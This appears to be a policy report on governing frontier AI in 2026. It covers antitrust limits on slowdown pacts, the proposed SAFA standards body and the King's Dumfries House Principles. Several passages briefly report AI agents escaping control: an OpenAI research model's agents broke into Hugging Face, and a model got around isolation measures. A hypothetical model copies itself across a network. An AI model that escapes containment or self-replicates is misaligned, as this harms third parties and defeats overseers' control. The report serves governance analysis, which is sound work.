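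Other evaluators got less. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, was reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needed Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praised both companies for letting evaluators in but concluded that neither had delivered the full access it promised.

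The companies also choose their own evaluators. The American Conservative noted that METR had received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Amodei's sister. It also reported that Anthropic would pay Accenture, another of its evaluators, $1 billion over five years. A rival deciding whether to trust a review would want to know both facts, though neither proves that the review is biased.

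On 30 November Anthropic slowed its own development by postponing the first stage of training its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading, which makes it less convincing to dismiss his September essay as marketing for the share sale, as some readers had.

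Losing six weeks is a real disadvantage when the leading American companies are only a few months apart. But six weeks is far less than the year or two Amodei had wanted, and no rival had to match it.

In the same November essay, Amodei proposed a law that would limit recursive self-improvement and control the pace of frontier development. It would let regulators block a company from training a model or using it internally, as well as from releasing it. He still opposed a complete pause, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable". The four companies had not announced a common limit on the pace of development by then, so the evaluators inside Anthropic had no such commitment to check.

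## What competition law lets rival developers agree

Amodei wanted rival companies to agree to limit the pace of AI development, but such an agreement may be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade in some way, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. A court can fine a company up to $100 million and send an executive to prison for up to ten years. Customers can also sue for three times their losses, and government officials who support the agreement cannot stop those lawsuits.

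### Condemned outright, or weighed

Once a plaintiff proves that rivals agreed to fix prices, rig bids, divide markets or limit output, courts condemn the agreement outright, or "per se", and the defendants cannot argue that the public benefited. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. If two rival developers agreed to cap the computing power they sell, a court would probably condemn the cap outright. If they jointly funded a laboratory to study deceptive models, the court would weigh the effects, and the developers would probably win.

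Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat an agreed slowdown as a limit on the quantity, quality or pace of production. If the agreement had no purpose beyond that limit, a safety motive would be unlikely to save it. A promise to invest jointly in safety research, with each company choosing its own timetable, would look very different. The companies could also argue that judges have little experience with safety pacts between AI developers, which is usually a reason to weigh an agreement before condemning it.

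Informal approval from government officials gives companies little protection under US antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support its price argued that federal officials had known about the scheme. The Supreme Court held that officials could not make it lawful by having "winked at" it, because Congress had specified how companies could obtain immunity. A joint pause by AI developers with only the White House's informal approval would have the same weakness.

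### The engineers and the carmakers

In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers had about 69,000 members, and its code of ethics forbade them to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. A town that wanted a bridge therefore could not compare engineers' prices before choosing one. The Society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners and that people would get hurt as a result.

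The Supreme Court rejected that defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), without deciding whether competitive bidding would make bridges less safe. Justice Stevens wrote that under the rule of reason, a court asks how an agreement affects competition and may not consider whether competition itself is good for the public. Badly made cars, drugs and aircraft parts can all kill people, so an exception for dangerous products would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". An industry that thinks competition is harming the public has to take its case to Congress.

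Amodei argues, much as the engineers did, that competition makes companies careless and that outsiders may suffer for it. So even if a court agreed to weigh the benefits and harms of a slowdown, it might refuse to count the main benefit. One expert in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a poll of competition experts by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, thought the engineers' case arguably prevents agencies from weighing safety against competition at all. The expert also feared that once safety counted, officials would soon be weighing whatever other social goals were fashionable.

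The case still leaves some room for agreements between rivals. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court told a lower court to examine more closely a professional body's limits on dentists' advertising. Patients cannot easily judge a dentist's work, so limits on misleading claims might have helped competition. Developers could similarly argue that a common safety test lets buyers compare models they cannot judge for themselves. That argument is harder to apply to a pause, which may mostly protect people who never buy the product. For example, Hugging Face was not a customer for the OpenAI research model whose agents broke into its systems.

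The carmakers' case shows why enforcers distrust industries that plan their safety work together. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to hold back pollution controls. According to the complaint, they shared patents and agreed that none would install a device before a date they had all accepted. They also allegedly told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. After the state approved devices from outside suppliers, the carmakers fitted the controls to their 1966 models.

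The companies settled later that year without admitting anything. The consent decree, a court order that both sides accept, barred them from conspiring to delay pollution controls and from exchanging certain technical information. The settlement came before a trial, so it does not bind other courts as a precedent.

The carmakers allegedly delayed the safety equipment, while an AI pause would delay the product until the safety equipment was ready. That difference might well sway a jury. In both cases, however, rivals choose a date together, and the carmakers also had a respectable reason for pooling their research on smog. An enforcer would want to know what prevented an AI pact from turning into the kind of collusion the carmakers were accused of, perhaps with the company furthest behind arguing for the longest delay.

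### From shared warnings to a joint pause

The table gives a rough ranking of four agreements that Larch and Rowan might make.

| Agreement | Example | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | Larch sends Rowan a new jailbreak | Low | Each company still makes its own decisions about products |
| Common test methods | Both use the same hacking test and report results in the same format | Low to moderate | The test could be designed to make a competitor fail |
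| Shared release threshold | Neither releases a model that completes 30% of the hacking tasks | High | It limits what customers can buy |
| Joint pause in training | Both stop training for six months | Very high | The limit on development is the whole agreement |

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce competition law, addressed the first kind in a 2014 statement on cybersecurity. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, their position is that companies that exchange technical details of attacks and defences are unlikely to get into trouble, provided they don't share prices, output or business plans. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange of jailbreaks fits that description well. In April 2026, however, a reporter asked Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, about the AI companies' joint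 work against Chinese copying. Assefi took no position on it but said the division monitors it, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

Industries often write common tests, and the legal risk depends mostly on who controls them. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit who feared competition from plastic recruited 230 people to join the association that writes the American electrical code and vote against allowing plastic conduit. They won the vote 394 to 390 and later lost an antitrust case over it. An AI test written only by the market leaders would raise the same suspicion, particularly if a smaller company's models kept failing it.

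A shared threshold goes further because it determines which models reach the market. Holland & Knight describe a possible version of Amodei's plan in which a model able to exploit software flaws by itself would need specified safety certificates before its developer could continue. The legal risk would depend heavily on how the companies adopted the threshold. If an independent body published it and Larch decided alone to respect it, Larch would have a much better defence than if it had first asked Rowan to do the same. The sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments each promised to set their own thresholds, which made the promises weaker as safety measures but easier to defend in court.

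A joint pause is the hardest agreement to defend because the companies produce nothing together that could justify it. Any company may still pause on its own, as OpenAI did in August.

### Four routes to permission

Rivals that want more legal certainty can ask for it in advance. The available routes differ mainly in whether they protect a company only from the government or also from private lawsuits.

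| Route | What it could cover | Likely time | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | One plan, described in advance | Usually several months | Lawsuits by customers and states |
| The 2004 standards law | A standards body's work on tests and standards | The body must give notice within 90 days of starting | The companies that take part |
| Defense Production Act agreement | Joint action approved by the government, possibly including a pause | About five months in 2020 | Anything outside the approved plan |
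| New statute | Whatever Congress chooses | Often more than a year | Whatever Congress leaves out |

In a business review letter, the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed plan. For joint ventures and information exchanges, it has aimed to answer within 60 to 90 days of receiving the necessary documents, though letters often take longer. During the pandemic it promised answers on urgent health projects within seven days, so speed depends partly on the priority it gives a request. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions.

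A letter would suit a common testing programme, and might suit a carefully written threshold. But it gives no immunity, and the department can change its position. In 2015 the department wrote that it had no plans to challenge new patent rules at the IEEE, a body that sets technical standards. Five years later, under different leadership, it warned in a second letter that people had misread the first and that parts of it were out of date.

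The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 is harder to change. It guarantees that courts will judge a standards body's work under the rule of reason. If the body notifies the two agencies in time, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses, not triple damages. To qualify, the body must be open, balance interests, work by consensus and allow appeals. The Act expressly excludes participating companies, so it could protect an AI standards body while leaving its founders open to suits for triple damages. It also does not protect an agreement to pause.

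The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to covering a safety agreement among rival AI developers. The president or a delegated agency can sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors to meet a threat to national defence, a term that includes protecting critical infrastructure. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Companies that follow the approved plan have a defence against antitrust claims, including private ones, for up to five years. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate deliveries of masks and other equipment. The agreement took effect in August, about five months after President Trump declared an emergency.

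An AI agreement would fit the Act less naturally, since the Act is mainly meant to increase production. A pause to protect power grids from runaway AI agents might still qualify, but the administration would have to sponsor it, and within three days Trump had rejected the idea of a slowdown.

Congress could settle the matter with a new law. In 2015 it gave companies an antitrust exemption for exchanging information about cyber threats, set to expire after ten years. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) supported a bill meant to stop competition law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow exemption. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, it would let AI companies share information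 about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. The exemption would not cover an agreement to stop training.

A new law could take a long time. The 2004 standards law took 15 months from introduction to signature, even though it was short and uncontroversial. In September 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. "It is a frustratingly slow process," said their sponsor, Jay Obernolte. Supporters of the Banks-Schiff exemption tried to move faster by attaching it to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

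Congress could also limit training directly, as Amodei proposed in November. Companies would need no exemption to obey such a law, because they would not be agreeing with each other. They can also lobby for it together, because the Supreme Court has generally protected joint campaigns for legislation since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr* (1961).

None of these permissions would apply in the European Union. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between companies that restrict competition, including by limiting "technical development". Companies can defend a restriction if it improves products or progress, benefits consumers, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition. They normally have to judge this for themselves, although the European Commission sometimes gives informal guidance. Its 2023 guidelines are fairly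 lenient towards voluntary standards that anyone may help write and use. But in 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler avoided a fine because it had reported the cartel. A European court would probably rank the four AI agreements in much the same order as an American one.

### The waiver dispute of 2026

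In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and that they needed no waiver to do so.

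Lehane and Amodei could both be right about the law, because they were probably talking about different things. Lehane was defending conversations about safety, which Asianet Newsable distinguished from a wider agreement to slow development. Amodei also wanted limits on the rate of progress, and thought some of the most useful coordination would be "legally challenging".

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, responded the same day. He said that companies asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time are seeking barriers to protect them from challengers, and that "all of my alarm bells go off". He was giving a personal opinion, and said Trump would set federal AI policy. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to rules written "by a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver".

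The Justice Department was more welcoming. Stanley Woodward, who oversees its antitrust work, said on 17 September that it was considering whether to update the 2014 cybersecurity statement to cover AI. Any frontier company with a concern could have a meeting, but none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by October companies had approached both Congress and regulators and were seeking a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, a much larger request than a narrow waiver for conversations.

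Few people outside the companies wanted to grant them an antitrust waiver. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, who enforced competition law under President Biden, argued that existing law was adequate. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* described resistance in Washington, and Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Almost all the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce poll opposed a special exemption, though many wanted guidance or prompt review letters. The lawyer Miller also thought existing routes left more room for agreements than the debate over a waiver suggested.

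Rival developers had little guidance on what they could agree. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. *The “Safety” Cartel*, from the newsletter aicentral, reports that they opened an inquiry into a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by the summer. The old guidelines would have been little help to the market leaders, because their main safe zone covered only companies with a combined market share of 20% or less. The Justice Department published guidance on AI on 3 December 2026, but *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) says it dealt with how prosecutors will judge a company's own controls.

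On 18 September, four consumers filed a class action in California, *Buist v. Anthropic*, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance, and contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses. It does not allege that the leaders' safety concerns were fake. It cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

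The consumers have a difficult case. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, and parallel behaviour alone is not enough. The leaders of three rival companies had endorsed Amodei's essay without agreeing on what "slow" meant, and Musk doubted that research would slow at all. But even a weak lawsuit costs money to fight, and a company's lawyers will have noticed that its request for permission was used as evidence against it.

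### Does the law block binding agreements?

Competition law probably blocks one kind of agreement, a private pact in which rivals limit training or releases and punish whoever breaks it. The features that would make such a pact work would also make it look like a cartel. Price-fixers need to catch cheats quickly and punish them, as Larch and Rowan do in the game. A shared auditor, monthly exchanges of evidence and a fine for the first company to resume training would all strengthen a safety pact, but a plaintiff's lawyer would show each of them to the jury as proof of conspiracy.

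Competition law leaves a company much freer to bind itself than to make agreements with its rivals. Larch could sign a contract with its hospitals, its insurer or the government under which it would pay heavily for releasing a model that had failed a stated test. This would carry little antitrust risk as long as Larch did not settle the terms with Rowan. The promise would be substantive and binding, but it would not end the race, since Rowan could carry on. The legal obstacle is therefore most serious where coordination would be most useful.

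However, competition law does not explain most of the gaps in the companies' existing promises. It did not require Anthropic to drop its unilateral commitment to pause, or stop any developer from letting an outside evaluator block that developer's releases. Two developers that wanted a shared release threshold could also test the law's limits by sending the Justice Department a draft agreement and asking for a review letter. The department might object, and a favorable letter would not stop consumers from suing, but Congress would then have a specific agreement to consider instead of a request for a broad exemption.

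## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for a joint standards body, SAFA, is the most concrete project rival developers have for agreeing on safety rules. The original proposal put the body under federal oversight, but within about ten weeks the plan no longer included it.

### Hassabis's proposal

The idea came from *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which Hassabis published on 14 July 2026, when he was chief executive of Google DeepMind. He proposed that the United States set up a standards body modelled on FINRA, the brokers' regulator, and funded mostly by industry.

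The body would first choose a set of benchmarks, or standard tests of ability. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "frontier-class", whatever country it came from and whether or not anyone could download it. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

Developers of frontier-class models would voluntarily submit them to the Authority for review up to 30 days before release, the same period as in President Trump's executive order of 2 June. The Authority would work with federal agencies and the National Laboratories to test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It would also look for signs that a model deceived people or tried to get around its safeguards.

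Hassabis wrote that once these tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US market. That would turn a voluntary promise to hand over models for testing into a binding rule against releasing any that fail. But he set no date for the change and did not say who would decide that the tests were good enough. He also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers if the danger became serious enough.

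In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said that independent experts would hold a majority on the board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. He hoped the body would be running before the end of the year. He called the June export controls on Anthropic's models "a bit of a wake-up call". Anthropic had spent two and a half weeks negotiating the models' release without an established procedure, so developers had commercial as well as safety reasons to want a predictable test.

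Fortune (2026) reported that the proposal quickly won support from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei favoured a stronger body, a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block model releases from its first day.

### How the plan lost its federal supervisor

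The White House seemed interested at first. Three days after Hassabis published his proposal, Bloomberg reported that officials were reviewing a FINRA-based plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy noted for the Council on Foreign Relations. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan, and the federal version stalled.

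Hassabis stopped running Google's AI efforts in August and said he would spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). He remained chair of Google DeepMind.

The three companies seem to have begun meeting in August or earlier, though the exact date is unclear. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that their talks were already under way when Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said on 15 September that they had been discussing safety for several weeks. The Straits Times reported that when OpenAI confirmed the work on a standards body, it traced the idea to Hassabis's proposal. On 24 September The Information reported that the companies intended to go ahead without government oversight.

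SAFA was still only planned in early December. A news aggregator had reported a formal launch around the start of October, but none of the three companies had confirmed it, and it conflicts with their reported target of late 2026 or early 2027. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported that on 30 November OpenAI was still calling for common industry standards, so that a company that took longer to secure its models would not lose out to faster rivals. Two days later, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) said the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay had produced "no new laws, no real enforcement".

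### Turning promises into tests

According to *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*, a report in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, SAFA's main job would be to turn the three companies' safety promises into specific, testable standards. It might also help developers test their models before release.

Specific standards would be useful because many existing promises are too vague to check. Suppose Larch, the invented developer, has promised "strong protection" against misuse in biology. A standard could require ten trained testers to spend 40 hours each trying to get the model to give instructions for growing a listed pathogen. The model would fail if more than one tester succeeded. Someone outside Larch could then tell whether it had kept its promise.

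Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all softened their promises to pause, and SAFA could not restore the original promises merely by measuring compliance with the current ones, however precisely. The companies also define severe harm differently, so SAFA would have to choose between a common threshold and a separate one for each company. A common threshold would be harder for a careless company to evade, but it would carry more risk under competition law.

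According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), the companies had approached two people about leading SAFA: Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI policy, and Arati Prabhakar, a former director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Their Washington experience could help if the companies later decide they want federal backing.

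Reports often describe SAFA as independent, meaning independent of the government. Its independence from the companies would depend on who pays for it, who appoints the board, and whether the founders can dismiss a chief executive whose findings they dislike. Hassabis's July proposal promised a board with an independent majority, which would help with the last two, but the September accounts of SAFA do not mention this.

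### Writing the tests or running them

The three companies had not decided whether SAFA would only write standards or would also test models itself. This choice would affect its budget, its access to secrets and how much anyone could trust the results.

If SAFA only wrote standards, outside auditors would do the testing. Larch would choose an auditor from SAFA's approved list, pay it and receive a report. SAFA could stay fairly small and would not need access to unreleased models. But auditors who compete for Larch's business may hesitate to fail it, and two auditors could apply the same standard differently. SAFA would need to check their work and remove bad auditors from its list.

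If SAFA ran the tests, the same team could examine every member's models and compare them directly. SAFA would also know immediately when a model failed. If it could share the result, a company that cheated would have less of a head start.

An in-house team could also keep its test questions secret. A developer that knows the questions can train a model to answer them without making it any safer. Hassabis wanted his proposed body to write tests in consultation with developers at first, and then, once it had the technical skill, to develop "held-out" tests that developers would not see in advance. He also wanted it to revise the tests regularly, perhaps every three months, and drop those that had become too easy.

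Testing would cost much more than writing standards. Hassabis expected it to require substantial funding for world-class specialists and a lot of computing power. The Frontier Model Forum's budget could not have paid for much of either. A body that writes the standard, runs the test and takes money from the company being tested also has a reason to avoid embarrassing results.

The government's existing testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could do the work instead. ETV Bharat reported that people in the industry doubt the center has enough expertise or money to examine the most advanced models properly. More money from Congress might solve that problem. Companies that say the government cannot test their models also have an interest in testing them privately.

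According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Elon Musk suggested another arrangement, in which rival developers would test one another's models before release. INPO, the nuclear operators' body, does something similar when it borrows engineers from other power companies, but AI developers compete much more directly. Rowan's engineers would see Larch's unreleased product, and Rowan might gain customers if they failed it. Or the two companies might quietly agree to pass each other's models.

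SAFA could combine the two approaches by running a few secret tests for the worst dangers itself and leaving everything else to approved auditors. That would limit the cost and still give it some test results the companies had not paid for.

### What SAFA would lack compared with FINRA

SAFA's founders have copied the basic form of FINRA, a private organisation that sets rules for its own industry. But FINRA's power comes mostly from federal law, and SAFA would not have that legal backing.

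| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA as reported | Could a contract create it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory membership | Yes | Voluntary review at first, compulsory tests later | No | No |
| Rules need a public agency's approval | Yes, the SEC's | Federal oversight, details open | No | Only with the agency's cooperation |
| Fines | Yes | Not mentioned | Not settled | Yes, within limits |
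| Expulsion | Yes, and it closes the business | Not mentioned, but failing models would eventually stay off the US market | Not settled | Yes, but the company could carry on |

The clearest reason for a statute is that it can make membership compulsory, whereas a contract binds only those who sign it. Mark Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and argued that each company should be responsible for its own products, so Meta seems unlikely to join voluntarily. A developer willing to take more risks than its rivals has the strongest reason to stay out. In his November essay, quoted by VandeHei and Allen, Amodei accepted that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

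An executive order might have been enough to give SAFA a federal supervisor, but Congress would probably have had to pass a law to create a general duty to join, or to implement Hassabis's final stage, in which every frontier model must pass a test before reaching the US market. The government took Anthropic's two models off the market in June without a new statute, but it used export controls, which are meant to keep technology from foreigners and are a clumsy way to enforce a safety standard.

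Public approval of rules is harder to classify. SAFA's founders could write into its bylaws that no standard takes effect until a federal agency approves it. But they could not make an agency review the standards, and members could later delete the clause. FINRA's members cannot remove SEC supervision, because federal law requires it.

SAFA could fine developers by contract, as sports leagues fine their clubs under rules that the clubs accept when they join. But American courts generally refuse to enforce a contractual penalty far out of proportion to the loss it covers. If Larch released a dangerous model, most of the loss would fall on the public, so SAFA might struggle to justify a fine large enough to deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A fine would also add to the antitrust risk.

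SAFA could also expel a member by contract but, as with the Frontier Model Forum, expulsion would hurt the member only if others cared about membership. For example, a hospital might refuse to buy from a developer without SAFA's approval, or an insurer might charge that developer more, but SAFA cannot impose those consequences itself.

One advantage of relying on contracts would be that an expelled developer could hardly repeat Alpine Securities' constitutional complaint against FINRA, because SAFA would have no government power.

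### Who writes the rules

Cohere's Aidan Gomez accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In a blog post on 13 September, he accepted that AI needs guardrails but wrote that the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

Large companies can benefit even from rules that cost them money. Suppose required tests cost $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion, but 10% for one that earns $200 million. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, made this point about Amodei's November plan. He called its requirements "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and said they would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use.

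Hassabis's proposal answers that version of the objection well. A start-up with a weaker model would have no obligations to the body, and any company could enter the frontier group by building a model that met the benchmarks. Open-source developers would have representatives on the board. Secret tests would also make it harder for established companies to design the testing around the strengths of their own products.

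The exemption has a drawback, because safety advocates have long warned about small models that people can download and strip of their safeguards. A business with few staff could also customise a downloadable frontier model, and the result could still score above the threshold. Hassabis did not explain whether the customised model would need a new test.

Gomez's question about whose interests the rules protect also applies to rules that are too lenient. Three companies that write their own standards could choose tests their next models will pass, and exempting start-ups would not prevent that. Independent board members, secret tests and a public agency able to reject weak rules would help. Hassabis proposed the first two, along with federal oversight. Because SAFA no longer includes federal oversight, it needs independent board members and secret tests more than the body he originally proposed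 did.

Excluding developers from writing the standards would lose much of the available expertise. Even without a regulator like the SEC to consult the public, SAFA could publish its drafts for comment and give Cohere and other outsiders a vote. The 2004 standards law gives it a modest incentive to do so, since the law protects only bodies that are open and balanced.

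## The King's meetings and the Dumfries House Principles

Cohere's Aidan Gomez had asked who gets to take part when AI companies write their own rules. When King Charles III sought common principles for AI in the autumn of 2026, he invited a much wider group than SAFA's three founders, including a Vatican adviser, a Chinese expert on AI governance, and executives who disagreed about whether to slow down. He had no power over any of them. The Next Web's *King Charles to host Huang and Hassabis at private AI summit* explained that a British monarch does not set policy or take sides on contested questions, but executives who ignore most invitations accept the King's.

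### From Dumfries House to Buckingham Palace

The first meeting took place on 17 September, five days after the four leaders called for slower development, at Dumfries House in Ayrshire, the headquarters of the King's charity. The Ditchley Foundation, which has run off-the-record transatlantic discussions for decades, organised it. Ditchley launched the finished principles at a Buckingham Palace reception on 4 December. The table combines attendance reports from Chan's *The king and AI* (2026), NDTV Profit's *King Charles III Urges Global AI Leaders To Establish Urgent Ethical Safeguards* (2026), LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats* and Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026).

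| | Dumfries House, 17 September | Buckingham Palace, 4 December |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, chair | Demis Hassabis |
| OpenAI | Sarah Friar, chief financial officer | George Osborne, head of OpenAI for Countries |
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang, chief executive | Representatives, without Huang |
| Anthropic | Representatives | Representatives |
| UK government | Kanishka Narayan, AI minister | Andy Burnham, prime minister |
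| Vatican | Paolo Benanti, adviser on AI | Miguel Maury Buendia, ambassador to Britain |

The chair of China's expert committee on AI governance also came in September, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο βασιλιάς Κάρολος σε ρόλο διαμεσολαβητή*, a Greek article that draws on the Wall Street Journal. Microsoft, Amazon, Salesforce and the chip designer Arm sent people to the palace, and Tim Berners-Lee, inventor of the World Wide Web, attended.

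Hassabis, Friar and Osborne are senior, but none of them was running a frontier developer. Hassabis had handed over Google's AI work in August, and Osborne, a former British finance minister, handles OpenAI's dealings with national governments. The six companies Ditchley named, whose people had contributed, did not include Meta or SpaceXAI.

Before the first meeting, a royal official told Politico that the King would keep his views to himself and "convene, engage, listen and encourage debate". But at the meeting, the King called the development of AI "intriguing and deeply concerning in equal measure" and asked whether people needed "sufficient means of control before it is all too late". Huang spoke next and argued that each company should hold back its own unsafe products, as it always had. Days later, Huang told the journalist Ezra Klein that if the labs cannot make their models safe,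 "we have to shut the labs down", which goes further than anything the meetings produced.

The King asked his guests to consider what fundamental principles should guide AI. Over the next eleven weeks, Ditchley ran confidential discussions in which people from the companies, government and universities worked on the text. The King later acknowledged robust debate and some disagreement, but because the discussions were confidential, outsiders cannot tell which company argued for or against a given sentence.

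In *Artificial intelligence and national security in 2025* (2025), the programme for an earlier conference, the Ditchley Foundation told participants that they were attending in a personal capacity and must never reveal who had said what. If Ditchley's usual rules applied again in the autumn, an executive could have accepted a sentence without committing the company to it.

### What the ten principles require

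The Times nicknamed the result "Machina Carta", after the charter that English barons forced on King John in 1215. That charter allowed 25 barons to seize the king's castles if he broke it. The Dumfries House Principles carry no penalty and no duty to report. In paraphrase, they hold that:

1. AI is essential to human progress.
2. Prudence at the frontier is common sense.
3. AI must serve people and the environment.
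4. Power brings responsibility, and those who hold it should answer to someone.
5. Humans must remain accountable where the stakes are highest.
6. All of this applies to the physical world as well as the digital one.
7. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design.
8. People should share the benefits and burdens of AI fairly.
9. AI can and should create fulfilling work.
10. AI can and should widen access to education for young and disadvantaged people.

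None of these headings describes an action that a company must take. Nobody could score companies on "prudence" the way Wang and colleagues scored them on the 2023 White House pledges, which named measures that a researcher could look for.

Under each principle's heading is a set of more specific "practical implications", according to Politico's account in Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026). The table marks the passages that come closest to a rule.

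| Passage | Could an outsider show a breach? | Who would be at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| People should be able to appeal to a human about the most consequential decisions in areas such as health and justice | Yes | Usually the organisation using the AI |
| Decisions to kill, convict, or deny someone care or liberty must remain human, and not just in form | Partly | An army, court or hospital |
| Children and vulnerable adults need particular protection from manipulation | In blatant cases | The company running the service |
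| Red lines on bioweapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems should require international agreement | Not until governments agree | The developer, once a rule exists |

Prudence at the frontier is the principle most relevant to the slowdown debate, and its heading is broad enough to cover both sides' positions. Hassabis told the palace reception that researchers need "time and space to get the science right". Huang, who rejects a coordinated slowdown, had said at Dumfries House that developers need more rigorous testing. A company that wants to release a model early can also cite the first principle and say it is serving human progress.

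The red lines would constrain a developer more, but they leave the decisive step to governments, whereas the Seoul signatories promised to hold back a model themselves if they could not make it safe. Someone would also have to define each line. Suppose that Larch, the invented developer, gives its new model access to a closed network, and in 3 of 100 trials the model copies itself to another machine. Larch has crossed a line that prohibits models capable of replicating, but if the line prohibits only replication in the outside world, Larch has run a useful test without crossing it.

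AP's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reported that humans must always be in control of the technology, but the heading in the text calls for human accountability, which is weaker. Control means that someone can stop a system before it does harm, while accountability may only mean that someone answers for the harm later. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company disclosed the attack, which was a form of accountability, but it had already lost control of the agents.

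Berners-Lee read the principles more strictly, telling guests that they require AI always to be constrained so that it cannot escape. On that reading, an outsider could say that OpenAI breached the principles when a research model got around the company's isolation measures on 20 September. OpenAI could reply that it did constrain the model but the constraint failed. The White House Accord of the same month is also unclear about whether a company has promised to take precautions or to achieve results.

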